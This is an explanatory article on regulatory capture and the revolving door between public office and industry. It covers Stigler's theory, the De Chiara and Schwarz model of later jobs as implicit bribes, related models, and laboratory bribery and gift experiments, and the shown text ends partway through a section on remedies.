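# Regulatory favours, captured offices and board seats for former officials

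## What regulatory capture and the revolving door are

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the companies that the office affects. The two are connected because a well-paid job is one thing a company can offer an official, and most countries allow officials to take such jobs after leaving office, sometimes after a waiting period.

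Hale, an invented official, runs the licensing office of a telecommunications regulator. A satellite company has applied for a block of radio spectrum. The application has strengths and weaknesses, and a fair-minded person could approve or reject it. Hale plans to leave government within two years and would like a seat on a company board. She approves the application, and eighteen months after leaving government she joins the satellite company's board.

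If the company promised the seat beforehand and Hale approved the licence in return, the seat is a bribe. If nobody promised anything, Hale decided as she thought right, and the company later gave her the seat out of thanks, it is a gratuity, a reward for an act already done. Bribery law often treats the two differently. In a third case, Hale has seen that accommodating heads of her office got board seats after leaving and combative ones did not. She leans towards approval and says nothing, while the company knows that her successors will notice what happens to her. This is an implicit exchange, in which a shared expectation links the favour to the reward without any spoken or written agreement. The hire may also be innocent, if Hale would have approved the licence anyway and the company wants somebody who understands spectrum rules.

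An outsider sees the same application, approval and appointment whether or not the company and the official made a deal. Thomas Wollmann, an economist at the Chicago Booth business school who has studied American patent examiners, told the school that he does not imagine companies phoning new examiners to offer jobs in return for patents. He thinks it more likely that examiners pick up a norm of considering their future careers when they decide on applications.

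### Stigler, Peltzman and Dal Bó

The economic theory of capture starts from the question of who wants regulation. George Stigler's answer, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), was that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may gain a great deal by using the state's power to coerce, which no company has. The cost is spread across millions of consumers, each of whom loses too little to study the matter or organise against it. The industry can also supply the votes and money that politicians need.

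Stigler illustrated the approach with the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new entrant, which the quota let them avoid.

Stigler wrote that the industry pays with campaign contributions and jobs for party workers, and he conjectured that legislative leaders also take much of their compensation outside politics. He suggested that many politicians are lawyers because anybody can send business to a congressman's law firm, whereas a company would have to bribe a physician. He offered no data for this. ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation, lists "employment in the political afterlife" among the payments in Stigler's scheme. Stigler had little patience with moral appeals to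 regulators. To get a different railroad commission, he wrote, one would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified it with the idea ever since. The article's central claim is too strong. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, published a more general version in which a politician weighs companies against voters and other groups and leans towards whichever support keeps her in office, so an industry gets part of what it wants.

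Peltzman has since softened the theory further. ProMarket reports that he admitted it has no place for public-interest campaigners such as Greenpeace. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples of rules that may do good on balance but still favour large firms: drug-safety requirements, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the bank rules of 2010, whose costs drove out many smaller banks. The fact that a rule suits the biggest companies is therefore weak evidence that they used their influence to get it.

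By 2006, when Dal Bó reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, the theory had grown to include revolving doors, lobbying through information, and threats. Dal Bó defines capture broadly as any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them.

In state capture, companies shape the laws and institutions themselves, not only how officials apply existing rules. For Hale's satellite company, that would mean drafting the spectrum statute or deciding who gets Hale's job. Authors draw the line between state capture and regulatory capture in different places. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection they edited, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture to include lawmaking, and several of Stigler's own cases were statutes. In the early 1930s, for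 example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

### Interest, information and outlook

Self-interest is the usual explanation for why officials come to favour an industry they regulate. An agency may depend on fees from the companies it supervises, the companies may back legislators who then pressure the agency, or the official may want one of the industry's better-paid jobs. Fear can also lead a regulator to favour a company that threatens political or legal retaliation.

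An official with no such motive may still depend on the industry for facts. The companies know how their products work, what a rule would cost and how customers behave, and the agency often has to ask them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that AI is especially exposed to this because the technology changes quickly, regulators know much less than the companies, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that frontier AI companies, whose models are among the most capable, could gain great influence over the regulatory system, and notes that this can happen without corruption.

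Influence can also work through shared and mostly unstated assumptions, which Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls "cultural capture". He argues that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own, someone of higher standing, or someone they know socially. Part of his support comes from experiments that did not involve regulators, in which trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the platoons had been put together at random.

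The revolving door contributes to this kind of influence even when no regulator is seeking a job in the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, and Kwak remarks that the people on the two sides of the table were the same people at different points in their careers. He describes a visit by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution in 2010. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, and the person replied, "No, I'm one of you." That person worked for the company's own bank regulator.

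It is hard to prove that a regulator's outlook decided a policy, because she always has other reasons for her beliefs. Kwak concedes this completely in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The possibility that outlook decided it still matters for policy. If Hale favours the satellite company because she has come to see the world as its engineers do, a ban on later board seats will not change her decision.

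### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and then became a vice-president at Comcast, a company the commission regulated. Capture seems plausible there, they write, but that is far from proof, just as a son's quarrel with his father days before the father's murder would make him a reasonable suspect but would not be enough to convict him.

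Under their standard, a researcher must first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring about this shift, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or gained from the change is not enough. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market the American case closest to meeting the standard, but they find the evidence on industry action elusive even there.

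The standard is hard to apply to an implicit exchange. If Hale favours the company because of how her predecessors fared, the company may have done nothing before her decision, and it may have had no intent to find. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some capture, but they think over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. They are probably right about public debate, but that is little help with a practice whose participants have no reason to leave evidence.

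They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or wholly replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced but not eliminated its benefits. California's 2018 privacy law shows why this distinction is useful. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened its requirements. Dickinson, who is sceptical of new technology statutes in general, presents the law as a warning about capture, but also says it meaningfully expanded users' rights. If he is right on both counts, this was weak capture at most, which does not justify having no law at all.

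### The favours, and the two routes to them

A regulatory favour is an official decision worth money to a company. Stigler sorted the policies that industries seek into four kinds:

- direct subsidies, such as the $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments that American domestic airlines had received by 1968, some of them without carrying mail;
- control over the entry of rivals, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had still not allowed a single new trunk airline by the time Stigler wrote;
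- measures against substitute products or in support of complementary ones, for instance curbs on margarine for the benefit of butter producers;
- price-fixing with the force of law behind it.

Officials grant many of the favours that now cause alarm by doing less. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules and enforcement to the industry's advantage "corrosive capture". Kwak cites the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, which let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was. Individual approvals and government contracts can also be favours. Hale's licence is both an approval and a barrier, since nobody else can use the same block of spectrum.

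Companies can seek such decisions by getting their own people into office, though a former employee may turn out to be independent. Former employees bring the company's outlook and have friends there. Some also have a financial tie, because some companies pay a bonus to staff who leave for government. A 2015 bill in the United States Congress proposed to ban these bonuses.

The other route is to reward officials after they leave office. The official then bears the risk, because he or she has to grant the favour first and trust the company to reward it later. Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, notes that the French call the move into business *pantouflage*, after putting on slippers, and the Japanese call it *amakudari*, "descent from heaven". Most countries allow such moves, at most requiring a cooling-off period during which certain jobs or contacts are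 off limits.

A director sits on the board that oversees a company's managers, appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and votes on the largest decisions. The work is part-time, and big listed companies usually pay an annual cash fee plus shares. An adviser gives opinions and introductions but has no vote on the board. The company pays a fee or retainer, or grants shares or options if it is young and short of cash. A lobbyist tries to influence officials on behalf of an employer or clients, for a salary or fees. Listed companies in the United States have to publish what they pay their directors, and many lobbyists have to register, but an advisory contract can stay private, so researchers know much more about directors and lobbyists than about advisers.

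### Two explanations for the same hire

One explanation for Hale's board seat is a quid pro quo, an exchange in which the official grants the favour because of the reward. The parties may have agreed on the exchange or merely expected it. The rival explanation, the knowledge hypothesis, is that companies hire former officials for their expertise and contacts, not to repay favours.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what officials do before they leave. If the quid pro quo is common, officials who later join the industry should be more lenient than colleagues with similar cases, especially towards the company that eventually hires them or the companies they would most like to work for. They should also become more lenient as their departure approaches. If companies hire officials for their knowledge, there is no reason to expect this leniency. Ambitious officials might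 even be tougher than their colleagues, because winning a hard settlement shows skill. Companies should also compete for the ablest officials and hire most where the rules are complicated. Researchers have found both patterns. Patent examiners fit the quid pro quo explanation better, while enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission fit the knowledge explanation better.

Neither pattern establishes motive. Ben Lourie, who studied financial analysts who went to work for companies they had covered, pointed out to Chicago Booth that a company is unlikely to hire someone with a low opinion of it. Favourable judgements would then precede job offers even if every judgement were honest. Toughness is ambiguous too. Ed deHaan, one of the researchers who studied the enforcement lawyers, acknowledges that the lawyers may have picked the cases that were easiest to win.

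The revolving door can do harm even if the knowledge hypothesis is true. Brezis describes officials who build up "bureaucratic capital" in office by adding rules whose loopholes they know better than anyone, and by cultivating the junior staff who will apply them. They can later profit from this legally by joining a board. If Hale had done this, the satellite company would be hiring her for real expertise, not to repay a favour, but the public would still have needlessly complicated rules.

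## Economic models of favours repaid with later jobs

No court would enforce a promise of a board seat in return for a licence. Once Hale has approved the satellite company's application, the company could save money by not giving her the seat. If she foresees this, she has no reason to do the favour, so it is not obvious how an implicit exchange could work.

For a long time economists mostly assumed this difficulty away. Jean Tirole pioneered the formal study of collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise in 1986, and in 1991 he and Jean-Jacques Laffont published a theory of regulatory capture. The standard remedy in this literature is to pay officials for revealing information that hurts the company. De Chiara and Schwarz point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023) that such models typically assume the company and the official can make a binding bargain,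 which economists have justified by citing emotions, reciprocity or reputation. Brezis and Weiss (1997) gave an account closer to the revolving door. They described a later job that pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn as an "implicit bribe", which a company will offer if lax regulation is worth more to it than the job costs.

De Chiara and Schwarz try to explain why the company would keep its word. In their model, the company rewards Hale because her successors are watching. Their paper has circulated since 2020, and the latest text dates from April 2023. It still seems to be a working paper, since there is no journal version in EconPapers' March 2026 publication list, *Details about Marco Alexander Schwarz*.

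### How a public hire makes the promise credible

The model has a company, a government and a long line of officials. The company wants permission for one new product after another. The government wants what is best for society as a whole, including the company's profits, but it cannot judge the products itself. For each product it employs a different official, who leaves the agency afterwards. The government commits itself at the outset to allow every product unless the official reports evidence of danger. Each round then runs as follows:

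1. The government announces whether it will pay the official a bonus for a damaging report.
2. The official examines the product. If it is safe, she finds nothing. If it is dangerous, she finds evidence, which she can sometimes hide at a cost to herself. She cannot invent evidence.
3. She reports publicly, and the government allows or forbids the product.
4. The company may offer her a job. She accepts it or takes her outside option, the best job she could get elsewhere.

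If there is only one round, the exchange fails. By the last step, the company already has its decision and gains nothing from generosity. It still hires Hale for her expertise, but offers only what another employer would pay. She can foresee this, so she reports honestly, because hiding evidence would hurt her and bring no reward.

With many rounds, the company has to consider the officials it will meet later, who can see that Hale's report was clean and that she then got a good job. Suppose each official hides evidence when she can, as long as the company has rewarded every clean report so far, and that all later officials report honestly if it ever fails to reward one. The company then rewards Hale to keep later officials cooperating. It need not feel grateful to her, although laboratory experiments suggest that reciprocity can matter too. The company and Hale never have to discuss the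 reward, because every new official can see from past hires what to expect.

A promise of a secret bribe would not be credible, because Hale's successors would not know whether the company had paid her, so it could cheat her without losing their trust. Paying her beforehand would not work either, because she could pocket the money and still report honestly. Officials could in principle tell their successors who had paid, but De Chiara and Schwarz show that this works only if passing on the message has no downside for the sender, and a leaked message could ruin the sender. An open bribe would solve the company's problem only where the authorities ignored it. A job is also visible, but the company can always say that it hired Hale for her knowledge.

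A former official's new job can influence successors at the agency only if they have some idea of what it pays. The paper argues that the job title is often enough for somebody who knows the industry, and that the pay of board members and managers is sometimes public. By the same reasoning, a confidential advisory contract should be a weaker inducement than a board seat, unless people at the agency hear about it. Rules that require companies to publish directors' pay may even help those companies show officials that they pay well.

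### The largest promise an official can believe

The company will keep its promise only if the future cooperation of officials is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it. This limits how much it can credibly offer. The limit depends on four quantities:

- G, the company's gain when the government allows a product;
- q, the probability that a product is dangerous;
- η (eta), the probability that the official cannot hide the evidence of danger;
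- δ (delta), the value the company puts on a dollar in the next round, as a fraction of a dollar now.

A fifth quantity, c, is the official's cost of hiding evidence when she is able to. The job has to pay at least c more than her outside option, or she will report what she found.

De Chiara and Schwarz draw their diagrams with q = 0.5, η = 0.8, c = 0.5, G = 20 and D = 30, where D is the harm a dangerous product does to other people. The units are arbitrary but can be read as millions of dollars. Half of all products are dangerous, and officials can hide the evidence for a fifth of those. The exchange therefore gets an extra product approved in one round out of ten, so the company gains an average of 2 per round.

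The company cannot tell an honest clean report from a dishonest one, so it has to pay the premium after both. Clean reports come in six rounds out of ten. If the premium is p, the company's average net gain per round is 2 − 0.6p. With δ = 0.9, all future rounds together are worth nine times as much as one round. The company will keep its word if p is no more than 9 × (2 − 0.6p), which gives a maximum of about 2.8. In general:

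largest credible premium = δq(1−η)G / (1−δqη)

Hale needs only 0.5, so the company can easily persuade her, and it will pay her barely more than that. The exchange becomes impossible only if the company cares so little about the future that the largest credible premium falls below c. This happens when δ is below the patience threshold:

patience threshold = c / (q(1−η)G + qηc)

With the paper's numbers, this is 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23. In what the paper describes as a loose interpretation, a low δ can also stand for infrequent dealings. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would have a δ of 0.23 if it dealt with the agency about once every fourteen years. Most regulated companies deal with their agencies far more often.

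The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Case | Cost of hiding evidence | Patience threshold | Largest credible premium at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' numbers | 0.5 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Ten times the stakes (G = 200, D = 300) | 0.5 | 0.025 | 28.1 |
| Ten times the stakes and ten times the cost of hiding | 5 | 0.23 | 28.1 |
| Authors' numbers, but officials can hide only 5% of the evidence (η = 0.95) | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.8 |

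When the stakes are ten times as high, the company can credibly promise ten times as much, and one case every 35 years would sustain the exchange. But this assumes that the official loses no more by hiding evidence than before. An official who would hide a minor fault might refuse to hide a lethal one, and the penalty if she is caught may be heavier. If her loss rises in proportion to the stakes, the threshold returns to 0.23. The harm to the public, D, is in neither formula, so it deters the exchange only if it troubles the official's conscience or increases her legal risk.

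If officials can conceal only 5 per cent of the evidence instead of 20 per cent, the threshold triples and the largest credible premium falls below 1. The chance of later discovery works in the same direction, because the company may lose its permission and the official may lose her reputation.

With these numbers, an individual hire is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Of every six clean reports, five are honest and one hides evidence, but the company gives all six officials the same well-paid job. So even in an industry where the exchange operates at full strength, most of the officials who benefit have done nothing wrong.

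The formulas show only when an exchange is possible. Honest reporting is also stable at any level of patience. If every official expects the company to pay only the going rate, none of them hides anything and the company has no reason to pay more. The model does not explain how an industry gets from one pattern to the other. It also assumes that officials punish a single broken promise by ending all cooperation for good. Real officials would probably forgive or overlook some broken promises, so the company could credibly promise less than the formula allows.

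### Bonuses, bans and toleration

Tirole's remedy of paying the official for damaging evidence works here too, but the bonus has to match what the company could offer. With the paper's numbers and δ = 0.9, the government would have to pay about 2.3 for each damaging report, or 27.6 if the stakes were ten times as large. The bonus is therefore least attractive when the company has most to gain, because the taxes needed to fund it do some economic damage and voters may resent large rewards for civil servants.

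A blanket ban on industry jobs for former officials stops a company from rewarding favours with jobs, but it also wastes whatever the officials' expertise would have added to the company's profits. De Chiara and Schwarz instead propose a conditional ban, under which an official who reports evidence against the company may later join the industry, but one who gives it a clean report may not. The company then cannot reward a clean report with a job, but it can still hire some former officials for their expertise.

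Welfare in the next table is the company's gain plus the value of the official's expertise, minus the harm to others and the cost of hiding evidence.

| Policy | Average welfare per round | Authors' numbers | If v = 1 | If v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate capture | (1−qη)G + v − q(1−η)(D+c) | 8.95 + v | 9.95 | 12.95 |
| Blanket ban | (1−q)G | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Conditional ban | (1−q)G + qv | 10 + 0.5v | 10.5 | 12 |

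In this model, the conditional ban is better than the blanket ban whenever the expertise has some value. It is better than toleration only while v is below 2.1. Above that, society loses more by keeping skilled people out of the industry than from the occasional dangerous product. If the stakes are ten times as high, the threshold rises to 20.1.

Setting q at 0.5 makes the conditional ban look better than a lower value would. Its advantage over a blanket ban is qv, and at 0.5 it lets half of all officials into the industry. If only one product in fifty were dangerous, it would exclude 98 per cent of officials, nearly all for honestly approving safe products. Good candidates might then avoid the agency or demand higher pay. De Chiara and Schwarz recognise that barring officials from industry jobs can raise the salaries officials ask for, but their welfare formulas do not include this cost.

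The paper also discusses two difficulties with a conditional ban. If officials could fabricate evidence, the ban would encourage them to do so, so the paper argues that other experts or a court should be able to review a damaging report. A company that values former officials highly might also spend less on safety, because an unsafe product improves its chances of being allowed to hire one. On the other hand, an official who has to work to find evidence will search harder if finding it allows them to take an industry job.

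The biggest practical obstacle is that the government has to know which decisions favoured the company. An American rule already bars procurement officials who award a contract above a certain value from taking pay from the contractor for a time afterwards. The paper suggests similar rules for outside experts who cast deciding votes to recommend a drug, and for patent examiners who granted weak patents. Hale's licence would be harder to classify, because a condition attached to it might either hurt or help the company.

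Most officials handle more than one case. In an extension with two reports per official, De Chiara and Schwarz find that if a ban on later jobs depends on only one report, it should be the first. The company can then offer a later job only to officials who have already reported against it, whereas if only the second report counted, it could always try to buy silence on the first.

A cooling-off period reduces the present value of the later job to the official. The paper concludes that the period's length should also depend on what she reported, and that a single period for every agency is unlikely to be right. A badly chosen period can leave the public, the company and the official all worse off.

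Companies could also get round a ban by paying the official through a law firm, consultancy or think tank, or by taking turns hiring one another's regulators, so De Chiara and Schwarz assume a ban that covers the whole industry and indirect payments. A ban could also lead companies back to bribery if the government doesn't police it. In a version of the model where the two sides can enforce an explicit bribe at some cost, the company uses either bribes or jobs, whichever is cheaper, never both. With δ = 0.9 and the paper's other numbers, it prefers bribes if arranging and enforcing them wastes less than about 16 per cent of the money. De Chiara and Schwarz think this may help to explain why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones, where monitoring is better and companies last longer.

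### When the open door helps the public

In De Chiara and Schwarz's basic model, the official's expertise comes with the job. In reality she has to acquire it, and the prospect of an industry job may encourage her to do so. Che makes this argument in *"Revolving Doors" and Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1992), published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1995. If Hale studies satellite engineering to make herself employable, she becomes better at judging satellite applications. She may also regulate more aggressively to show companies how capable she is.

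Che goes further and argues that even collusion can benefit the public. An official who hopes to sell her silence must first find something worth hiding, so she investigates more thoroughly, and when a deal falls through she reports what she found. Suppose Hale would find 20 per cent of serious faults if she had nothing to gain, and 60 per cent if she hoped to profit from them. If half of her attempted deals failed, she would report 30 per cent of the faults, and the public would be better off than if she had nothing to gain. If only a quarter failed, she would report 15 per cent, and the public would be worse off. The argument therefore depends on how often such deals fail, which is very hard to observe. It is also weaker when the exchange is implicit, because there is no negotiation to break down.

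*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) examines investment by public utilities. Once a company has built a power station, it cannot undo the investment, and the regulator may be tempted to please consumers by holding prices too low for the company to recover its costs. A company that expects this will not build. The managers could invest and the regulator could allow a fair return in exchange, but each needs a reason to keep its part of the bargain.

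Salant finds that there is very little incentive to invest when managers' and regulators' fixed terms end at the same time, because nobody has a future reward to protect as the end approaches. Staggered terms and a revolving door can strengthen that incentive, provided each side responds to what the other did before. A regulator who expects to work for the company later still has a future reward to protect at the end of her term.

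Salant's mechanism is close to the one in De Chiara and Schwarz, where a later job also makes an unenforceable understanding credible. The welfare results differ because in Salant's model the regulator repays the firm by allowing a fair return on an investment that consumers need, whereas in the other model she hides a danger from them. An industry may well offer both opportunities. For example, the regulator who lets a utility recover the cost of its power station may also decide whether the station is safe.

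### Officials who profit from complicated rules

Whereas Che's official raises her market value by learning useful things, officials in Brezis's model raise theirs by building up bureaucratic capital, which consists of needless rules and useful connections. Officials sell this capital to companies, and because building it up takes effort, they produce more of it when companies pay more.

A company gains only if its former regulator has more of this capital than its rivals' former regulators. If the satellite company hires Hale and its competitor hires somebody equally well connected, neither gets ahead, but both have to pay because either would fall behind if it alone hired nobody. In equilibrium the spending cancels out and is pure waste from society's point of view.

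Brezis then asks why a government that wants economic growth would allow this. She argues that able regulators are good for growth but could earn more outside the public sector. Letting them profit later is a way to recruit them without raising their salaries. She proves that a government seeking the fastest possible growth would allow some bureaucratic capital, and that officials left to themselves will create more than that.

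Brezis illustrates this with a numerical example. At the government's preferred point, bureaucratic capital is 0.76, the regulator's ability is 2.08 and growth is 12.02. When officials choose for themselves, the figures are 1, 2.10 and 11.95. They create almost a third more bureaucratic capital, while ability rises by only about 1 per cent and growth falls slightly. She chose the parameters to make the calculation easy, so the small loss of growth is not an estimate of the actual loss.

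Her case for tolerating the practice depends on public pay being low. A government that paid regulators what they could earn elsewhere could recruit the same people without the redundant rules. Where voters or legislators will not accept such salaries, there is a real trade-off between recruiting these people and avoiding redundant rules, though a government could still try to simplify the rules directly.

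The policy conclusions depend heavily on the model. *Regulating the Revolving Door of Regulators* observes that capture models support restrictions on later jobs to prevent corruption, while models based on bureaucratic capital make the revolving door easier to accept. De Chiara and Schwarz do not fit this division neatly, since they would tolerate capture when expertise is valuable enough.

### What each model predicts

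If De Chiara and Schwarz are right, officials should be more lenient where a long-lived company deals with the agency often, has a lot to gain and can reward them visibly. Patent examination involves such repeated dealings, since at least six law firms each filed more than 10,000 applications with the American patent office over fifteen years. Counting hires may not reveal whether favours were repaid, because in the basic model the company also hires officials who reported against it. It values their expertise but pays them only the going rate. Researchers should therefore check whether lenient officials receive better pay or higher rank. The hire itself suggests a repaid favour when the official would be worth more to another employer, because the company then has no ordinary reason to hire her.

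One proposed test distinguishes this mechanism from the purchase of contacts. Some agencies forbid former officials to deal with their old colleagues. Such a rule should reduce hiring if companies hire former officials for access, but it should make no difference if they hire them to show current officials that leniency is rewarded.

Che's model implies that officials who hope for an industry job will prepare better and enforce more strictly than their colleagues, especially in cases where companies can see how skilled they are. A ban on later jobs should therefore weaken enforcement. According to Salant, a ban would instead do harm by leading regulated companies to invest less, and the harm would depend on whether regulators and managers leave office at the same time.

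Brezis's model implies that agency heads who can expect good jobs in the industry will make more rules, but will not show special leniency towards the company that later hires them. A company should gain from such a hire at its rivals' expense, while the industry as a whole gains nothing. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior American regulators who move between government and business enforce more strictly and manage more complex regulations than those who do not. The stricter enforcement fits Che's model and the greater complexity fits Brezis's, but agencies with complicated rules may attract people whom companies also want. A better test would be whether the rules became more complicated after those officials arrived.

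## Laboratory experiments on favours that cannot be enforced

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a company rewards a helpful official only because her successors are watching. People may also repay favours because they feel they ought to. Economists have tested this by paying students to play games in which one person can help another at a third party's expense and nobody can enforce repayment. In a laboratory, researchers can see payments and favours that people would hide in real life. None of the experiments described here offers the official a later job, so they test only parts of the exchange.

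### A bribery game

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (2002), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, paired students as a firm and an official. According to the 1999 working paper by Abbink and colleagues, 108 people took part at the University of Bonn, and each pair stayed together for 30 rounds. The instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery. They earned "talers", which the experimenters later exchanged for cash. Each round ran as follows:

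1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers. Making an offer cost it 2 talers, even if the official refused.
2. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, on the assumption that money means more to an official than to a large firm.
3. The official then either decided honestly, which gave each of them 36 talers, or granted a favour, which gave the firm 56 and herself 30.

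The official already had the bribe when she decided whether to grant the favour, which would cost her 6 talers. If both players cared only about their own money and reasoned perfectly, there would be no bribes. In the last round the official would keep any bribe and decide honestly, so the firm would offer nothing. With no future cooperation to protect, both would do the same in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

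The students behaved quite differently. Firms offered 4.6 talers on average, and officials granted the favour in 64.5 per cent of rounds. The most common offer was 6 talers. If the official granted the favour in return, each player ended up with 48 talers, 12 more than from an honest decision. Firms offered on average about 2 talers more after a favour than after an honest decision. Pairs varied a great deal. One official never granted the favour, while two granted it every time.

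In another version, every favour also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The total loss of 48 talers was twice what a pair gained from a repaid bribe of 6. The harm made no visible difference to either bribes or favours.

The researchers then kept the harm and added a 0.3 per cent chance, each time an official accepted a bribe, that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. If the official accepted a bribe in all 30 rounds, the total risk was 8.6 per cent, low enough for bribery to remain profitable on average. But offers fell by about 35 per cent and favours by about a third. Most participants also underestimated how quickly the risk added up. Abbink and colleagues suggest that anti-bribery campaigns should emphasise the danger of discovery, since appeals to the public harm may achieve little.

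The second half of that advice rests on weak evidence. Each person harmed in the game lost only a little and never learned who had caused the loss. *You Owe Me*, discussed below, suggests that decision makers hold back when one person would lose enough. *Externality and framing effects in a bribery experiment* revisits the null result on harm because that result could influence the choice of anti-corruption policies.

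### A new partner in every round

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink (2004) tested the idea in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* by rerunning the riskiest version of the bribery game with another 54 students, with firms and officials randomly re-paired every round. Firms and officials could no longer build relationships, and a firm could not reward a particular official next time.

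The table gives the results of all four versions, from the 1999 working papers.

| Version of the game | Average bribe offered (talers) | Rounds in which the official granted the favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, no harm to others | 4.58 | 64.5% |
| Same partner, harm to others | 4.52 | 65.0% |
| Same partner, harm to others, risk of losing everything | 2.93 | 43.8% |
| New partner each round, harm to others, risk of losing everything | 1.65 | 14.3% |

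Rotation therefore reduced favours by two-thirds. Firms made no offer in about two-thirds of rounds, and officials were less likely to repay the offers they received. Judging from the totals, officials granted the favour after roughly four in five offers from a regular partner, but after about two in five from a new one. Abbink thinks smaller bribes are unlikely to explain this difference.

Repeated dealings made the exchange much more common, as the economic models predict. But some officials repaid a stranger even though it cost them money and could bring them nothing later. These repayments may slightly overstate pure reciprocity, because Abbink had divided each session into groups of three firms and three officials without telling the participants, so a firm met the same official again more often than it would have expected.

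Later experiments also found that rotation affects officials' behaviour. Bühren (2020) ran bribery games in China and Germany. In both countries, officials who took a bribe were less likely to reciprocate when dealing with strangers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* adds that German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2021), officials had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

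The games leave out the drawbacks of rotation. Officials who keep changing posts need more training and know less about each case. If Hale's agency moved her every year, she would have less time to form ties with the satellite company, but she would also understand less about satellites and might depend more on what the company told her.

### A small gift and somebody else's money

A company can give an official a small gift without asking for anything in return. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) tested whether such a gift influences a decision the recipient makes on someone else's behalf. The participants were 740 students in Munich (American Economic Association, *You owe me*, 2017).

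In the main version, a decision maker chose one of two products for a client and received a wage of 20 tokens per round, whichever she chose. The producer of the chosen product earned 16 tokens and the other producer earned nothing. Before anybody saw the products, one producer received an extra token and could keep it or pass it to the decision maker. If he passed it on, it doubled to 2 tokens, a tenth of her wage. Partners changed after every round, and neither the client nor the producers learned which product she had picked, so she had no financial reason to favour the giver.

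Each product was a gamble with two equally likely payoffs for the client. In one round, the potential giver's product paid 10 or 14 tokens, while the rival product paid 17 or 19. The rival's lower payoff was better than the giver's higher one, so a decision maker who cared about the client had an easy choice.

In an earlier version of the paper, based on 356 students, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) report that decision makers picked the client's preferred product 92 per cent of the time when gifts were impossible. When a producer gave the gift, they chose his product in 68 per cent of rounds, compared with 34 per cent when gifts were impossible. They chose it almost half the time even when it was as clearly inferior as in the example. When he kept the token instead, they chose his product in only 21 per cent of rounds, often rejecting it even when it was the better one.

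In the published data, the effect of giving the gift is somewhat smaller and the effect of withholding it slightly larger. Malmendier and Schmidt estimate that giving it raised the chance of selection by 29 percentage points and withholding it lowered the chance by 15.

When decision makers bought the product for themselves, a gift no longer helped a clearly inferior product. In a small supplementary test where they bought for a client, some of the giver's products were worth on average 16 tokens less than the rival's, and in those rounds the gift did not improve the giver's chances. Reciprocity seems to be strongest when somebody else pays and the loss is moderate.

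The usual economic theories of generosity do not explain this behaviour. Choosing the giver's product takes 16 tokens from the other producer, so a decision maker who wanted to help people in general, or to reduce inequality, would do what was best for the client. The decision makers were also not naive about why they had received the gift. Malmendier and Schmidt propose that a gift creates a bond, so that the recipient gives more weight to the giver's interests, especially if the gift was better than expected. The same mechanism would explain why decision makers punished a producer who could have given something and did not.

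The decision makers estimated quite accurately how often they had chosen what the client wanted, but they thought that gifts had influenced others more than themselves. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a similar finding from a survey of medical residents, in which 39 per cent believed that gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing and 84 per cent believed that the gifts affected other doctors.

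### Disclosure, size limits and pay

Malmendier and Schmidt also tested some common remedies. Telling clients about the gift and the decision had little effect. The estimated influence of the gift fell from 29 to 22 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

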